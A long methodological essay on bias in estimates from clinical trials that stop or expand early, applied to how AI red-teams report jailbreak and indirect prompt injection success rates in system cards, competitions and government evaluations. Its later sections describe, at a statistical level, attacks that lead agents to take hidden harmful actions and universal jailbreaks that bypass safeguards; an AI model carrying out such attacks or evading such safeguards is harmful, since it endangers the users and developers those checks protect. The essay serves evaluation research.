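### An infinite average error

*Conditional bias reduction can be dangerous* (Berckmoes, Ivanova and Molenberghs, 2018) uses one of the simplest sequential designs to prove that larger trials don't fix the problem near the boundary.

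Suppose each observation comes from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so the true effect is zero. The researchers collect $n$ observations and stop if the sum is zero or more. Otherwise, they collect another $n$. Half of such trials stop at the first look.

The naive estimate is the average of all the observations. Its mean absolute error, the average size of its error regardless of direction, is about $0.68/\sqrt n$. This shrinks towards zero as $n$ grows, from 0.068 when $n$ is 100 to 0.0068 when $n$ is 10,000.

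Now take the conditional maximum likelihood estimate $\theta_c$ for a trial that stopped. Let $z$ be the sum divided by $\sqrt n$, and let $x=\sqrt n\,\theta_c$. The correction has to solve

$$z=x+\frac{\varphi(x)}{\Phi(x)}$$

The right-hand side is the average value of $z$ among stopped trials if the true effect were $\theta_c$. It is always positive, and for very negative $x$ it is close to $1/|x|$. A trial that stops with a small $z$ therefore gets an $x$ of roughly $-1/z$, which is about −10 when $z$ is 0.1 and about −100 when $z$ is 0.01.

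The chance of landing so close to the boundary is small, but it shrinks only about as fast as the values of $x$ grow. The chance that $z$ falls between 0.001 and 0.01 is about a tenth of the chance that it falls between 0.01 and 0.1, but the values of $x$ are about ten times as large. Each range therefore adds about 0.92 to the average error on the scale of $x$. The range from 0.0001 to 0.001 adds another 0.92, as does each smaller range after it, so the total is infinite. Dividing by $\sqrt n$ to return to the scale of the effect still leaves an infinite average error for every $n$.

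The published proof derives a lower limit for the average error, counting only results at least a certain distance from the boundary, and shows that this limit grows without bound as that distance shrinks.

Most stopped trials land well away from the boundary, so their corrections are moderate even though the average is infinite. But the errors near the boundary all point the same way, so in this design a method meant to reduce conditional bias makes it infinite. A statistician would throw out an estimate of −100, but doing so changes the estimation method, and somebody would have to work out its bias again.

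The argument applies to any design with a one-sided boundary and some chance of landing close to it, including the 50-and-100 design. It fails if the trial can stop in both directions. Suppose that design also stopped for harm, at a test statistic of −2.797. A very harmful treatment would then nearly always stop the trial at the lower boundary, so harm would no longer be a good explanation for a result of 2.9. The conditional estimate for that result would be about 0.07 instead of −0.95. This is still a drastic cut from 0.41, but not an absurd one.

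### Nine estimators compared

Grayling and Wason evaluated nine estimators in five two-stage trial settings. They calculated each estimator's bias and mean squared error separately for trials that stopped and trials that continued, and for all trials together. The nine were the naive estimate, both versions of Whitehead's correction, the marginally and conditionally unbiased estimates, the conditional maximum likelihood estimate, a marginal and a conditional median-unbiased estimate, and a shrinkage estimate from Shimura and colleagues.

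Shimura's estimate is meant to moderate the conditional correction for trials that stop early. It subtracts the conditional bias, but calculates that bias at a compromise between the naive estimate and a guess made before the trial, usually the effect the trial was designed to detect. For the trial that stopped at 2.9, a guess of 0.30 gives an estimate of 0.26, and a guess of 0.50 gives 0.34. Both estimates are believable, but they depend partly on the guess, which didn't come from the data.

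No estimator was best on every measure. The marginally unbiased estimate often had a large conditional bias and a large squared error. The conditional maximum likelihood estimate did well on conditional bias when the trial could stop for either benefit or futility. When the trial could stop only for futility, the same estimate had extremely large bias and squared error, a failure that Berckmoes and colleagues had proved. In one comparison, Grayling and Wason removed only the option to stop for benefit from a survival trial, adjusting its size to match, and this estimate went from one of the best to one of the worst.

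They suggest the conditionally unbiased estimate for anyone interested only in trials that reached the second stage. If every measure matters, they prefer either version of Whitehead's correction, since the two gave almost identical results. However, using Whitehead's correction on a trial that stopped early requires knowing how much information its second stage would have had. When that is hard to predict, they suggest Shimura's estimate instead. They also recommend repeating the comparison for each new design, because the ranking depends so much on the stopping rule.

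One of Grayling and Wason's five settings resembles a red team's expansion rule. In this cancer trial with a single group of patients, researchers treated 12 people and went on to another 23 only if at least two responded. The trial could stop early only for futility, and the conditional maximum likelihood estimate performed extremely badly. For readers who care about the trials that continued, Grayling and Wason narrow the choice to the conditionally unbiased estimate or the naive one. They add that formulas based on the normal distribution fit yes-or-no outcomes poorly unless the sample is very large, and that exact binomial calculations should usually replace them.

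## Do statisticians agree that the estimate should be corrected?

Statisticians accept the bias formulas but disagree about whether a reader should care about the conditional bias, the marginal bias or neither. For most trials that stop early, the published estimate is uncorrected.

### The case for conditioning

Troendle and Yu argued for the conditional correction on the grounds that anyone who reads a trial's results knows when it ended, in a passage that Robertson and colleagues reprint. A marginally unbiased estimate is right on average only because it is too high when trials stop early and too low when they continue. They doubted that this would satisfy a scientist who knows that the trial stopped at its first look. Underestimates in trials that continue don't help a doctor who has to act on a trial that stopped, and most of those continuing trials are hypothetical repetitions.

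For such a reader, a marginal correction can even make the estimate worse. In the cannabis trial, it lowered an estimate that was probably already too low. An anonymous reviewer raised this point with Robertson and colleagues, who see value in both kinds of estimate but slightly prefer conditional ones. Fan, DeMets and Lan offered the conditional correction only as an addition to the marginal ones, mainly for trials that stop at a very early look.

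The case for correction is clearest when a trial compares several treatments and carries only the best one forward. Nobody will use the treatments it dropped, so underestimating them can't make up for overestimating the one it kept.

### What happened in real trials

*Randomized Trials Stopped Early for Benefit* (Montori, Devereaux and colleagues, 2005) reports a search of the medical literature that found 143 such trials. Half of those counting events such as deaths or heart attacks stopped after 66 events or fewer. In the median trial, patients on the new treatment had the event about half as often as the others (a risk ratio of 0.53). Montori and colleagues considered effects this large implausible.

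They also found that trials with fewer events reported much larger effects. This alone doesn't prove that the estimates were too high, since small trials need a large estimate to stop early. Measuring the error requires other evidence about the true effect.

The same research group therefore planned to compare trials that had stopped early with trials that had not. In their protocol, *Stopping randomized trials early for benefit*, Briel, Lane and colleagues (2009) predicted that later trials of a treatment would find smaller effects than a trial that had stopped at a "random high".

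*Stopping Randomized Trials Early for Benefit and Estimation of Treatment Effects* (Bassler, Briel and colleagues, 2010) compared 91 trials stopped early for benefit with 424 others that addressed the same 63 questions. Reviewers who could not see the trials' results judged whether the questions matched. For each question, the researchers divided the risk ratio from the stopped trials by the risk ratio from the others. The average was 0.71. If the other trials found a risk ratio of 0.80, for example, the stopped trials would typically find 0.57, which is a 43% reduction in risk instead of a 20% reduction. For 39 of the 63 questions, the trials that had not stopped early showed no significant benefit when pooled.

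The gap was smaller when the stopped trials had more events. In the regression model, adding 1,000 events to a stopped trial would move the ratio from 0.71 to 0.87. Whether a trial had a formal stopping rule made no significant difference once the model adjusted for the number of events.

### Was the comparison fair?

Several statisticians objected in letters that the medical journal *JAMA* printed in July 2010 under the heading *Bias and Trials Stopped Early for Benefit*. Berry, Carlin and Connor compared the analysis to a trial that assigns patients to the treatment group after seeing that they did well. A trial's results determine whether it stops early, so the stopped trials were bound to look better than the rest.

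Goodman, Berry and Wittes added that a similar gap would appear if every trial ran to completion and someone sorted them by result. The 50-and-100 design shows how large this effect can be. Suppose many 400-patient trials test a treatment with a true effect of 0.30, and none stops early. The quarter with the highest estimates will average 0.43 and the rest 0.26, a gap of 0.17. With early stopping, the gap between stopped and continued trials is only slightly larger, at 0.21 (0.48 against 0.27).

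This shows that the highest estimates from completed trials are too high by 0.13, but the estimates from the stopped trials are still too high by 0.18 on average.

Goodman, Berry and Wittes argued that bias is a property of a study's procedures and is "not logically applicable to a subset of results". This definition seems too strict, since the average error among stopped trials is well defined and the conditional formulas calculate it. They still advised readers to shrink an implausibly large estimate from a single trial of any kind towards the range of effects found in other studies. Where several trials exist, they thought averaging the results would have the same effect.

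Guyatt, Bassler and Montori replied that they had also compared the stopped trials with all trials pooled, including the stopped ones. That comparison gave a ratio of 0.85, so the stopped trials still showed larger effects. They accepted that the best figure might lie between 0.71 and 0.85.

Asikanius and colleagues summarise a related argument that Freidlin and Korn made in 2009. Freidlin and Korn found that trials that stopped early overestimated the effect only slightly more than a suitable subset of positive fixed-size trials did. They concluded that if the monitoring plan is well designed, stopping with at least half the planned information has a negligible impact on estimation.

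This is consistent with the 50-and-100 design, in which trials that stop at exactly half the information overestimate an effect of 0.30 by 60%, because the two results use different comparisons. The estimate after early stopping is 0.18 above the true effect, but only about 0.05 above the average for the top quarter of completed trials, which is 0.43. Compared with all completed trials that had a significant result, which average 0.33, the excess would be 0.15. The conclusion therefore depends heavily on which completed trials count as similar. Bassler and colleagues also criticized Freidlin and Korn for not considering treatments with small or no true effects, for which the overestimate after early stopping is largest.

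Statisticians agree more about how to combine trials. Goodman (2007), in *Stopping at nothing?*, argued that the average estimate from trials with stopping boundaries is very close to the true value. This is consistent with Schou and Marschner's advice to keep trials that stopped early in a meta-analysis.

This assumes that the other trials are run and published. Guyatt, Bassler and Montori noted that stopped trials often carry more weight in pooled results than theory predicts. They suggested that journals might be less likely to publish unfavourable trials, or that a published success might discourage further trials. In either case, the underestimates that should balance the stopped trials' overestimates would be missing.

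In their letter, Ellenberg, DeMets and Fleming agreed that trials stopped early tend to overestimate benefits and said researchers should adjust for this more often. But they called the bias modest and easy to remedy, and did not think it should discourage anyone from stopping a trial when patients' lives are at stake.

### Why a Bayesian can ignore the stopping rule

Shrinking an estimate towards plausible values does not require knowing the stopping rule. Bayesian statisticians have a principled reason for leaving the rule out.

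Suppose one trial planned to recruit exactly 200 patients, while another planned 400 but stopped at 200 because it crossed its boundary. Both have the same data. The probability of the second trial's data and its decision to stop is

$$\Pr(\text{data and stopping}\mid\theta)=\Pr(\text{data}\mid\theta)\times\Pr(\text{stopping}\mid\text{data})$$

The last factor does not contain the true effect $\theta$, because the rule depends only on the data. Once the data are observed, the two trials' likelihoods therefore differ only by a constant factor, which doesn't affect which values of $\theta$ fit the data better.

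A Bayesian analysis starts from a prior, a distribution describing what effects were plausible before the trial, and multiplies it by the likelihood to get the posterior, which describes what is plausible afterwards. The same prior and likelihood always give the same posterior, so on this view the two trials support exactly the same conclusions.

The same reasoning applies to the red team with 2 successes in 100 attempts. If every attempt succeeds independently with probability $p$, the likelihood is proportional to $p^2(1-p)^{98}$ and peaks at 2%, whether the team planned 100 attempts from the start or expanded after an early success. An analyst doesn't need to know the expansion rule, as long as it used only the recorded results.

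This also explains what goes wrong with the conditional maximum likelihood estimate near a boundary. For a trial that stopped, the ordinary likelihood is the product of two parts:

$$\varphi(Z_1-\theta\sqrt{I_1})=\bigl[1-\Phi(a)\bigr]\times\frac{\varphi(Z_1-\theta\sqrt{I_1})}{1-\Phi(a)}$$

The likelihood can be split into the chance of stopping and the conditional likelihood. Robertson and colleagues credit Marschner with a general version of this split. The conditional estimate uses only the conditional likelihood. For the trial that stopped with a test statistic of 2.9, the estimate was −0.95. But if the true effect were −0.95, the chance of stopping for benefit would be about one in $10^{21}$. The conditional estimate can take this value only because it leaves out the chance of stopping, which rules the value out.

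### What the prior has to do

With a flat prior, which treats all effects as equally plausible, the posterior for that trial centres on the naive estimate of 0.41, so the analysis makes no correction. Shrinking the estimate requires a more informative prior.

Suppose the true effects of new treatments follow a bell curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of $\tau$. The posterior mean is then

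$$\hat\theta\times\frac{I}{I+1/\tau^2}$$

where $I$ is the information when the trial ended. If $\tau$ is 0.3, a trial that stops at the first look keeps 82% of its naive estimate, and one that runs to the end keeps 90%. The estimate of 0.41 becomes 0.34. Early stopping leads to more shrinkage here simply because the trial has less data. The boundary appears nowhere in the formula.

If the prior describes the treatments correctly, shrinkage is enough to remove the average error among stopped trials. About 12% of trials in the 50-and-100 design would stop at the first look. Their naive estimates would average 0.56, while their shrunken estimates and true effects would both average 0.46.

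That result depends on the prior. If the true effects had a standard deviation of only 0.1, the treatments whose trials stopped would have an average effect of 0.15. An analyst who still assumed a standard deviation of 0.3 would report an average effect of 0.37. The prior therefore needs support from other evidence, such as past trials of similar treatments.

The statistical model must also be right, including its assumption of one constant effect, and the decision to stop must depend only on data in the analysis. If the investigators stopped partly because they had heard about good results from another trial, their decision contains information about the treatment that the likelihood omits.

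Frequentists judge a method by how it performs over repeated trials at each possible true effect, without averaging over a prior. By that standard, the stopping rule still matters. For a treatment with a true effect of 0.30, the shrunken estimates from stopped trials average 0.39, which is better than the naive average of 0.48 but still too high.

Intervals have the same problem. With a flat prior, the Bayesian 95% interval is identical to the ordinary one. If researchers check the data up to ten times and stop as soon as that interval excludes zero, it will wrongly exclude zero for 19% of treatments that do nothing, by Pocock's calculation. A Bayesian can answer that the flat prior poorly described what anyone believed, since it treats enormous effects as just as plausible as small ones. But a regulator deciding whether to approve a drug may not want the error rate to depend on whose prior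 is right.

Neither side has made a mathematical mistake. The Bayesian approach seems more useful for interpreting a single trial when there is good evidence about similar treatments, because it uses that evidence and avoids absurd estimates near the stopping boundary. Without such evidence, the choice of prior can change the estimate as much as the correction would have.

### Official guidance and actual practice

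In its 2019 guidance on adaptive designs, which Robertson and colleagues quote, FDA tells researchers running a group sequential trial to plan an adjusted estimate in advance and report it. If no suitable method exists for a more complicated design, FDA says they should evaluate the extent of the bias and present the estimates with appropriate cautions. FDA also published the E20 guidance on adaptive designs in 2025, but only as a draft.

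Asikanius and colleagues note that regulators generally expect little or no bias in the main estimate, but that their guidance does not discuss the difference between conditional and marginal bias. This is a serious gap because the two corrections can move an estimate in opposite directions, and either could count as an adjustment for the design.

Most researchers make no adjustment. Robertson and colleagues cite a review of 68 group sequential trials in leading medical journals. Of the 46 that had stopped early, only 3 disclosed any correction for bias. Most of the 46 had stopped for futility, when the exact size of the effect may seem less important, but a separate review of 19 cancer trials that stopped early found no corrected estimates. In Montori and colleagues' older collection of 143 trials, 14 reported some adjustment for early stopping, but only 5 of those adjusted the estimate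 itself, while the other 9 adjusted just the confidence interval or p-value.

Robertson and colleagues suggest several reasons. Many researchers believe the bias is negligible, sometimes without checking, and many may not know that corrected estimates exist. Software for calculating them is also scarce.

Asikanius and colleagues, who work for regulators, drug companies and universities but give their personal views, do not consider conditional corrections a good default for communicating results. They object to the extra variance, the absurd results near the boundary, and the available confidence intervals, which are somewhat ad hoc and may contain the true effect less often than they should. They find it appealing to report a median-unbiased estimate with an interval and p-value based on the same principles, but say there is no consensus on a preferred method.

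Robertson and colleagues recommend publishing an adjusted estimate alongside the naive one, and choosing the main adjusted estimate before seeing the results so that nobody can pick the most flattering one. They also suggest reporting, for a range of plausible true effects, how large the naive estimate's bias would be and the chance of stopping. This requires a known stopping rule, but it lets readers see the possible error without accepting a single corrected number.

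## What do red-teams do after a success, and what do they report?

A trial's protocol states when the trial may stop. Red-teams rarely publish such a rule, so readers have to infer the expansion rule from what AI developers, testing companies and government institutes write about their results. Documents from 2025 and 2026 point to four responses to a success. A red-team may stop attacking that behaviour, attack the same weakness further, move to other behaviours, or report the flaw and test again after a fix.

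### Stop, press on, move or retest

Stopping at the first success is best documented where red-teams report how long that success took. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, gives the time its experts needed to find the first universal jailbreak, which is an attack that gets past a model's safeguards across a range of harmful requests.

For success rates, this rule is mostly an inference. Developers publish many of their rates in system cards, the reports on capabilities and safety tests that accompany a new model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test that the model passes at a budget of $n$ attempts only if it never gives harmful help. After one success, further attempts can't change that score, so a red-team could save effort by stopping, but OpenAI does not say whether the testers stop.

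Some developers clearly keep attacking after a success. In its system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic describes an automated attacker that made 200 attempts in each of 14 scenarios where the model operates a computer. About 15 of the 2,800 attempts succeeded, all in the same scenario, so the attacker must have continued after its first success.

The evidence that red-teams continue to attack after a success is more mixed. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI details GPT-Red, an AI that attacks its own models* (2026) reports that OpenAI's automated attacker discards failed attacks and that successful ones "get pushed harder". This is a trade-press account, and OpenAI's own announcement says only that the attacker iterates.

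OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes a process closer to a two-stage trial. Four private red-teaming organisations spent over a month looking for universal jailbreaks. An attack first had to produce prohibited output on several examples, which OpenAI used as a "first pass heuristic" before assessing attacks on longer tests. As in the two-stage cancer trial that Grayling and Wason analysed, early successes determined what received further testing. But OpenAI does not report the number of examples or the pass mark.

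Gray Swan AI, a red-teaming company, ran a public competition in which people could move freely between targets. In *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) found a group of 63 nearly identical successful attacks from one participant that worked in 21 scenarios and against nine models. This shows that the participant reused a working attack, but we can only infer that they moved to new scenarios because of earlier successes.

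Retesting after a fix is the best documented of the four. OpenAI's policy for GPT-5.6 is to reproduce each reported jailbreak, mitigate it and test again. UK AISI did several rounds of this with OpenAI and found universal jailbreaks for cybersecurity misuse in every round, often within hours. OpenAI worked to block each one, but UK AISI expected further testing to find similar attacks. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about UK AISI's work with OpenAI and Anthropic, Davies describes the same cycle with earlier models. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports a universal jailbreak of GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious cyber query OpenAI had supplied.

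Fixing a system after a successful attack changes the estimand, because the success rates before and after the fix describe different systems. In OpenAI's automated search for jailbreaks of GPT-5.6, the best attack initially succeeded on 10.0% of a set of cybersecurity tasks, and on none after further mitigations. The 0% applies only to that attack, which OpenAI had studied in order to block it. The 10.0% may be too high because it comes from the best attack in a very large search. If OpenAI chose that attack by its results on the same tasks, luck probably raised its measured success rate.

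Even a single round may cover several systems. In an earlier collaboration on biological misuse, OpenAI let UK AISI switch off some safeguards so that it could test the others separately. A success rate pooled over such a round would combine attempts against different sets of defences.

### How the response changes the rate

What a red-team does after a success can change the success rate it reports, even if the system never changes. Suppose a red-team attacks two scenarios. In the weak one, each attempt has a 20% chance of success, and in the strong one, no attempt works. The table gives the share of attempts that succeed, pooled over many such red-teams.

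| Rule | Average attempts, weak scenario | Attempts, strong scenario | Share of attempts that succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make 50 attempts at each scenario | 50 | 50 | 10% |
| Stop at the first success, or after 50 attempts | 5 | 50 | 1.8% |
| Make 50 attempts, then 100 more if any succeeded | 150 | 50 | 15% |

Under all three rules, the red team breaks one of the two scenarios (the chance of 50 failures in the weak scenario is negligible), but the per-attempt success rate varies eightfold across the rules. Pooling many teams' attempts removed the bias when every attempt had the same chance of success, but it doesn't help here because the rule determines how much of the testing goes to the weak scenario.

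Stopping at the first success lowers the pooled rate and continuing after it raises the rate, so a reader who doesn't know which the red-team did can't tell whether its rate is too high or too low.

### One competition, two denominators

In the three-week Gray Swan competition, 464 participants competed for $40,000 in prizes by attacking AI agents, which are models that use tools such as email or a code editor to carry out tasks. Each attack was an indirect prompt injection, meaning an instruction hidden in material that the agent reads while working for someone other than the attacker. An attack generally succeeded only if the agent took a specified harmful action and did not reveal this in its reply.

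Participants could attack any of 13 models, which appeared under random names, and could switch model or scenario at any time. An attempt was judged only if the participant chose to submit it after seeing the agent's response. In most scenarios, a program checked the agent's actions and a language model scored its reply.

After removing duplicates, Dziemian and colleagues counted 271,588 attempts, 67,634 submissions and 8,648 successes. Successes were 3.2% of attempts and 12.8% of submissions.

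The higher rate covers only the quarter of attempts that participants submitted after seeing what the agent had done. They presumably favoured attempts that looked successful. The lower rate, which Dziemian and colleagues use, counts every unsubmitted attempt as a failure. Some of those might have passed, for example if a participant didn't recognise a success or saw no point in submitting another. The lower rate is still the better measure of success per attempt, though perhaps slightly low.

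This gap, like a judge's errors, does not depend on when testing stopped, so a correction for early stopping would not remove it.

Participants' free choice of target also affects the overall success rate. They made about 19,600 attempts on Gemini 2.5 Pro, of which 8.5% succeeded, and about 12,000 on Claude Opus 4.5, of which 0.5% succeeded. The combined success rate for these two models is 5.5%. With equal numbers of attempts on each, it would have been 4.5%, with no change in either model's security.

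Dziemian and colleagues acknowledge that effort was uneven and that a few skilled participants had a disproportionate influence. They argue that the ranking of models is still informative, because most models faced between 130 and 160 different attackers and those with more attackers did not clearly have higher success rates. Their argument seems reasonable where the differences between models are large. They also warn against reading the absolute rates as measures of security in real use.

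The published intervals are probably too narrow. For scenarios in which the agent used software tools, the success rate was 4.82%, with a 95% interval from 4.68% to 4.96%. That interval is about as wide as 90,000 independent attempts would give. But the attempts were not independent, because they came from at most 464 people, who reused their own attacks.

The organisers judged each attack only once because repeating all of them was impractical. They later reran a selection of the successful attacks on the same models, and many failed. On the Claude and GPT models, at least half worked again. An attack selected because it worked once has a naive success rate of 100%, and the reruns show how much that overestimates the true rate.

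### What the system cards count

Anthropic used attacks from a later Gray Swan competition to compare its own models with those of other developers. From attacks on 28 new scenarios, it selected 1,130 that worked well across several models. It then reported the chance that an attacker succeeds within 1, 10 or 15 attempts.

The table's last column gives the within-15 rate that would follow from the one-attempt rate if every attempt had the same independent chance of success.

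| Model | One attempt | Within 15 attempts | Within 15, if chances were equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% | 3.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 5.5% | 7.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 20.0% | 37.6% |

The reported within-15 rates are all lower than the equal-chance formula predicts. Rounding may explain part of the gap for the Claude models, but not for GPT-5.6 Sol. Successes against Sol must have been concentrated in some attacks or scenarios.

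The choice of $k$ also affects the comparison between models. Sol's success rate is about 15 times that of Opus 5 with one attempt, but 10 times with 15 attempts. Anthropic tested its own models without additional safeguards and the others through their public services, which may have had some, so the gap could be larger if none of the models had them.

Anthropic excludes one model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, from direct comparison because it was a target in the competition that supplied the attacks, so participants had been able to adapt their attacks to it. In its card for Astra, OpenAI gives a similar warning about a fixed set of jailbreaks that automated attackers had written to beat earlier GPT models. Those earlier models were therefore bound to do worse on them.

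For tests with an attacker that adapts to the model, Anthropic reports both the share of attempts that succeeded and the number of scenarios with at least one success. These are the results for Claude Opus 5 with extended reasoning and no additional safeguards:

| Setting | Attempts per scenario | Attempts that succeeded | Scenarios broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 200 | 0.56% | 13 of 40 |
| Computer use | 200 | 0.54% | 1 of 14 |
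| Web browsing | 10 | 3.70% | 11 of 129 |

The per-attempt rates for coding and computer use are almost identical, but the attacker broke a third of the coding scenarios and only one computer-use scenario. About 7.5% of attempts succeeded in that computer-use scenario.

The two measures can move in opposite directions. When Anthropic added a safeguard to Claude Mythos 5 that inspects what the agent reads, the share of coding attacks that succeeded fell from 0.45% to 0.41%, while the number of broken scenarios rose from 8 to 11 out of 40. Both changes are small enough to be chance, but if a card reported only one measure, the choice of measure would determine whether the safeguard appeared to help or hurt.

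Fixing the number of attempts at 200 removes one problem, because an early success doesn't change how many attempts follow. But for the coding test, the attacker had already trained on the same 40 scenarios against earlier models, and the denominator doesn't include that practice. The rate therefore describes an experienced attacker and gives little information about the effort needed to gain that experience.

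In a newer card, Anthropic tests Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 against prompt injection with a fallback that users would encounter in its products. When a safeguard blocks a request, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, can answer it instead. The resulting rate is for the model and fallback together, so comparing it with the rate for a model alone would mix the effect of the new model with that of the fallback.

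### GPT-Red and its average

OpenAI uses GPT-Red, an automated attacker, to test its models and to generate attacks for training them. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) explains that the attacker sends a prompt, observes the response and tries again to reach a set goal. Each test environment specifies what GPT-Red can control, such as part of a webpage or an email, and what counts as a success. OpenAI trained the attacker alongside a group of defending models, rewarding it for successful attacks and the defenders for resisting them while completing their tasks.

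OpenAI defines GPT-Red's success rate as the average over all attempts in environments that it kept out of training, so first tries and later refinements count equally. If GPT-Red failed nine times in each environment and succeeded on the tenth try, its average would be 10%, the same as if every attempt had an independent 10% chance of success. But within ten attempts it would break every environment in the first case and only about 65% of them in the second.

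The average also depends on how many attempts each environment receives. As in the example with two scenarios, stopping after a success would give weak environments less weight, and continuing would give them more. OpenAI's definition doesn't specify whether red-teamers stopped or continued.

TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that GPT-Red's indirect attacks had average success rates of 3.77% against GPT-5.6 Sol, 3.32% against Terra and 2.94% against Luna. In the Astra card, OpenAI instead reports the share of attacks resisted, which rose from 96.23% to 99.79%. The 96.23% corresponds to Sol's 3.77% attack success rate, so the success rate fell to 0.21%.

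By GPT-Red's average, Luna is slightly harder to attack than Sol. Luna is easier to attack on the Gray Swan attacks, which succeeded within 15 attempts 43.9% of the time against Luna and 20.0% against Sol. The attackers, environments and kinds of rate all differ, so the published figures can't show which difference matters most.

OpenAI also reports the share of scenarios broken, such as 84% for GPT-Red and 13% for human attackers against GPT-5.1. Readers need to know the number of attempts behind each figure to interpret that comparison.

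### Time to a first bypass

UK AISI often measures effort in hours of expert work. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two models released six months apart. An expert took 10 minutes to find and apply a publicly known attack that made the first model answer requests for help with biological misuse. The second model took more than seven hours, about 40 times the effort, and required a new attack. The two attacks performed similarly once found.

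Attack time varies greatly with the target. Davies describes one model that took about five hours to break for biological misuse but about 10 minutes for other harmful requests. Some providers' latest models took around 30 minutes and others around five hours. He calls attack time a "pretty rough metric".

Time to first success does have a statistical advantage over a success rate, because its definition includes stopping at the first success. If independent attempts succeed 2% of the time, the first success takes 50 attempts on average, and the average over many test runs will be close to 50. If each run were instead reported as a success rate (one success divided by the number of attempts), those rates would average 8%, as calculated earlier.

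A single search time is a very uncertain measure of how hard a model is to break, though. Suppose two models are equally hard to break, and a bypass is equally likely to turn up in any minute of searching. If one expert attacks each model once, one search will take at least 40 times as long as the other about 5% of the time. If UK AISI's two figures each come from a single search, they are only moderate evidence by themselves that the models differ in difficulty. The better evidence is that a known attack worked on the first model, while the second required a new one.

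Expert time also depends on the expert's access and experience. In testing GPT-5.6, UK AISI had access to the reasoning of OpenAI's safety monitor, the exact wording of its policies and immediate feedback from its classifiers. OpenAI notes that real attackers would have none of this, so they would probably need longer. Months spent attacking one company's models also shorten an expert's search on the next model, even if that model is no weaker.

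### What the totals leave out

To apply a correction from clinical trials, we need to know the size of the first batch, its results and the rule for continuing. Published red-team results usually give only totals. For example, OpenAI reports over 700,000 GPU-hours of automated search for GPT-5.6 jailbreaks and measures its outside testing in weeks. Readers can't tell from either measure how many attempts came before the first success.

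The order of successes and failures matters because the same total can come from very different sequences. In the earlier example of 2 successes in 100 attempts, the success rate among attempts made after the first batch was 1.25%. If both successes had come in the first batch, that rate would have been zero. With a first batch of 50 and one success in each half, it would have been 2%. Dziemian and colleagues publish a curve of cumulative successes for each model, which rises roughly in line with attempts, but it combines all participants' attempts and so can't show what an individual did after a success. The organisers shared the full data with UK AISI and its US counterpart, so researchers there may be able to find out.

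The reason for continuing is harder to recover, even from a complete log. A red-team might make another 80 attempts because one of the first 20 worked, because it had always planned 100, or because the developer had just installed a fix, and the log of successes and failures could be identical in all three cases. In the first case the expansion rule biases the naive rate, in the second there is no such bias, and in the third the later attempts test a different system.

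## What would the correction do if every attempt had the same chance of success?

A simple case helps show whether the correction could ever work for a red team. Every attempt succeeds with the same probability $p$, independently of the others. The judge makes no mistakes, and nobody changes the system or the attack during the test. Before starting, the team writes down its expansion rule, which is to make 20 attempts, stop if they all fail, and make 80 more if at least one succeeds.

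The team then gets 2 successes in 100, as in the opening example. Only $p$ is unknown, so the methods from clinical trials apply directly and reduce the estimated rate from 2% to about 1.1%.

### Trials that stop when nobody responds

Most of the trials discussed so far stopped when the results were good, but this red team stops when the results are the worst possible for the attacker.

Cancer researchers use the same kind of rule in phase II trials, which are small studies of whether a drug shrinks tumours often enough to justify a larger trial. *What inference for two-stage phase II trials?* (Porcher and Desseaux, 2012) describes the usual form, Simon's design. Researchers treat $n_1$ patients and stop for futility if $r_1$ or fewer respond. Otherwise they treat $n_2$ more. They don't stop early for success, because they want more data on a promising drug. The red team's rule is Simon's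 design with $n_1=20$, $n_2=80$ and $r_1=0$.

Real trials have also used $r_1=0$. In the kidney cancer trial described in *Neoadjuvant cabozantinib restores CD8+ T cells*, the plan was to treat 11 patients, stop if none responded, and otherwise treat 6 more.

There is good reason to focus on the runs that continue. *Conditionally unbiased estimation in phase II/III clinical trials* argues that if a trial can't stop early for success, researchers will reasonably want to make a claim only when it reaches the second stage. Feng, Koopmeiners and colleagues (2009) took the same view of screening tests for disease in *Conditional estimation of sensitivity and specificity from a phase 2 biomarker study*. They expected most candidate tests to fail and needed good estimates only for those that completed the study, since these would go on to a larger one. They therefore judged each estimator by its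 average among studies that reached full enrolment, and the conditionally unbiased estimate did very well by that measure.

A red team similarly has little to write about after twenty failures, so the success rate that readers see will probably come from an expanded run.

### How large is the bias?

Write $q=1-p$ for the chance that an attempt fails. All 20 early attempts fail with probability $q^{20}$, so the team expands with probability $1-q^{20}$.

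Over all runs, the first 20 attempts produce $20p$ successes on average. All these successes come from runs that expanded, because the other runs had none. The expanded runs therefore average $20p/(1-q^{20})$ early successes. If $p$ is 1%, the average over all runs is 0.2 successes, but only 18% of runs expand, so those runs average 1.1. The 80 later attempts are unaffected and average $80p$ successes.

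With $n_1$ first attempts and $N$ in total, the expanded runs' pooled rate is too high by

$$\text{bias if expanded}=\frac{n_1\,p\,q^{n_1}}{N(1-q^{n_1})}$$

A run that stops reports zero, which is too low by $p$. Weighting the two errors by how often they occur gives

$$\text{overall bias}=-\left(1-\frac{n_1}{N}\right)p\,q^{n_1}$$

Here is what the two formulas give for the 20-then-80 rule.

| True success rate | Chance of expanding | Average rate if expanded | Average rate over all runs |
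|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2% | 1.1% | 0.02% |
| 1% | 18% | 1.9% | 0.35% |
| 2% | 33% | 2.8% | 0.93% |
| 5% | 64% | 5.6% | 3.6% |
| 10% | 88% | 10.3% | 9.0% |
| 20% | 99% | 20.0% | 19.8% |

The bias hardly matters for a system that is easy to break, because nearly every run against it expands, but it matters a lot for a robust one. An expanded run has at least one success in 100 attempts, so its measured success rate is at least 1%, even if the true rate is 0.1%. A reader who saw only expanded runs would find it hard to tell a true rate of 0.1% from one of 0.5%.

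In percentage points, the bias among expanded runs never exceeds $1/N$. The early successes that triggered the expansion add at most one extra success on average, however many attempts follow, so the bias shrinks as the team adds attempts. With a true rate of 1%, the average reported rate among expanded runs would be 1.9% if the team added 80 attempts and 1.2% if it added 480.

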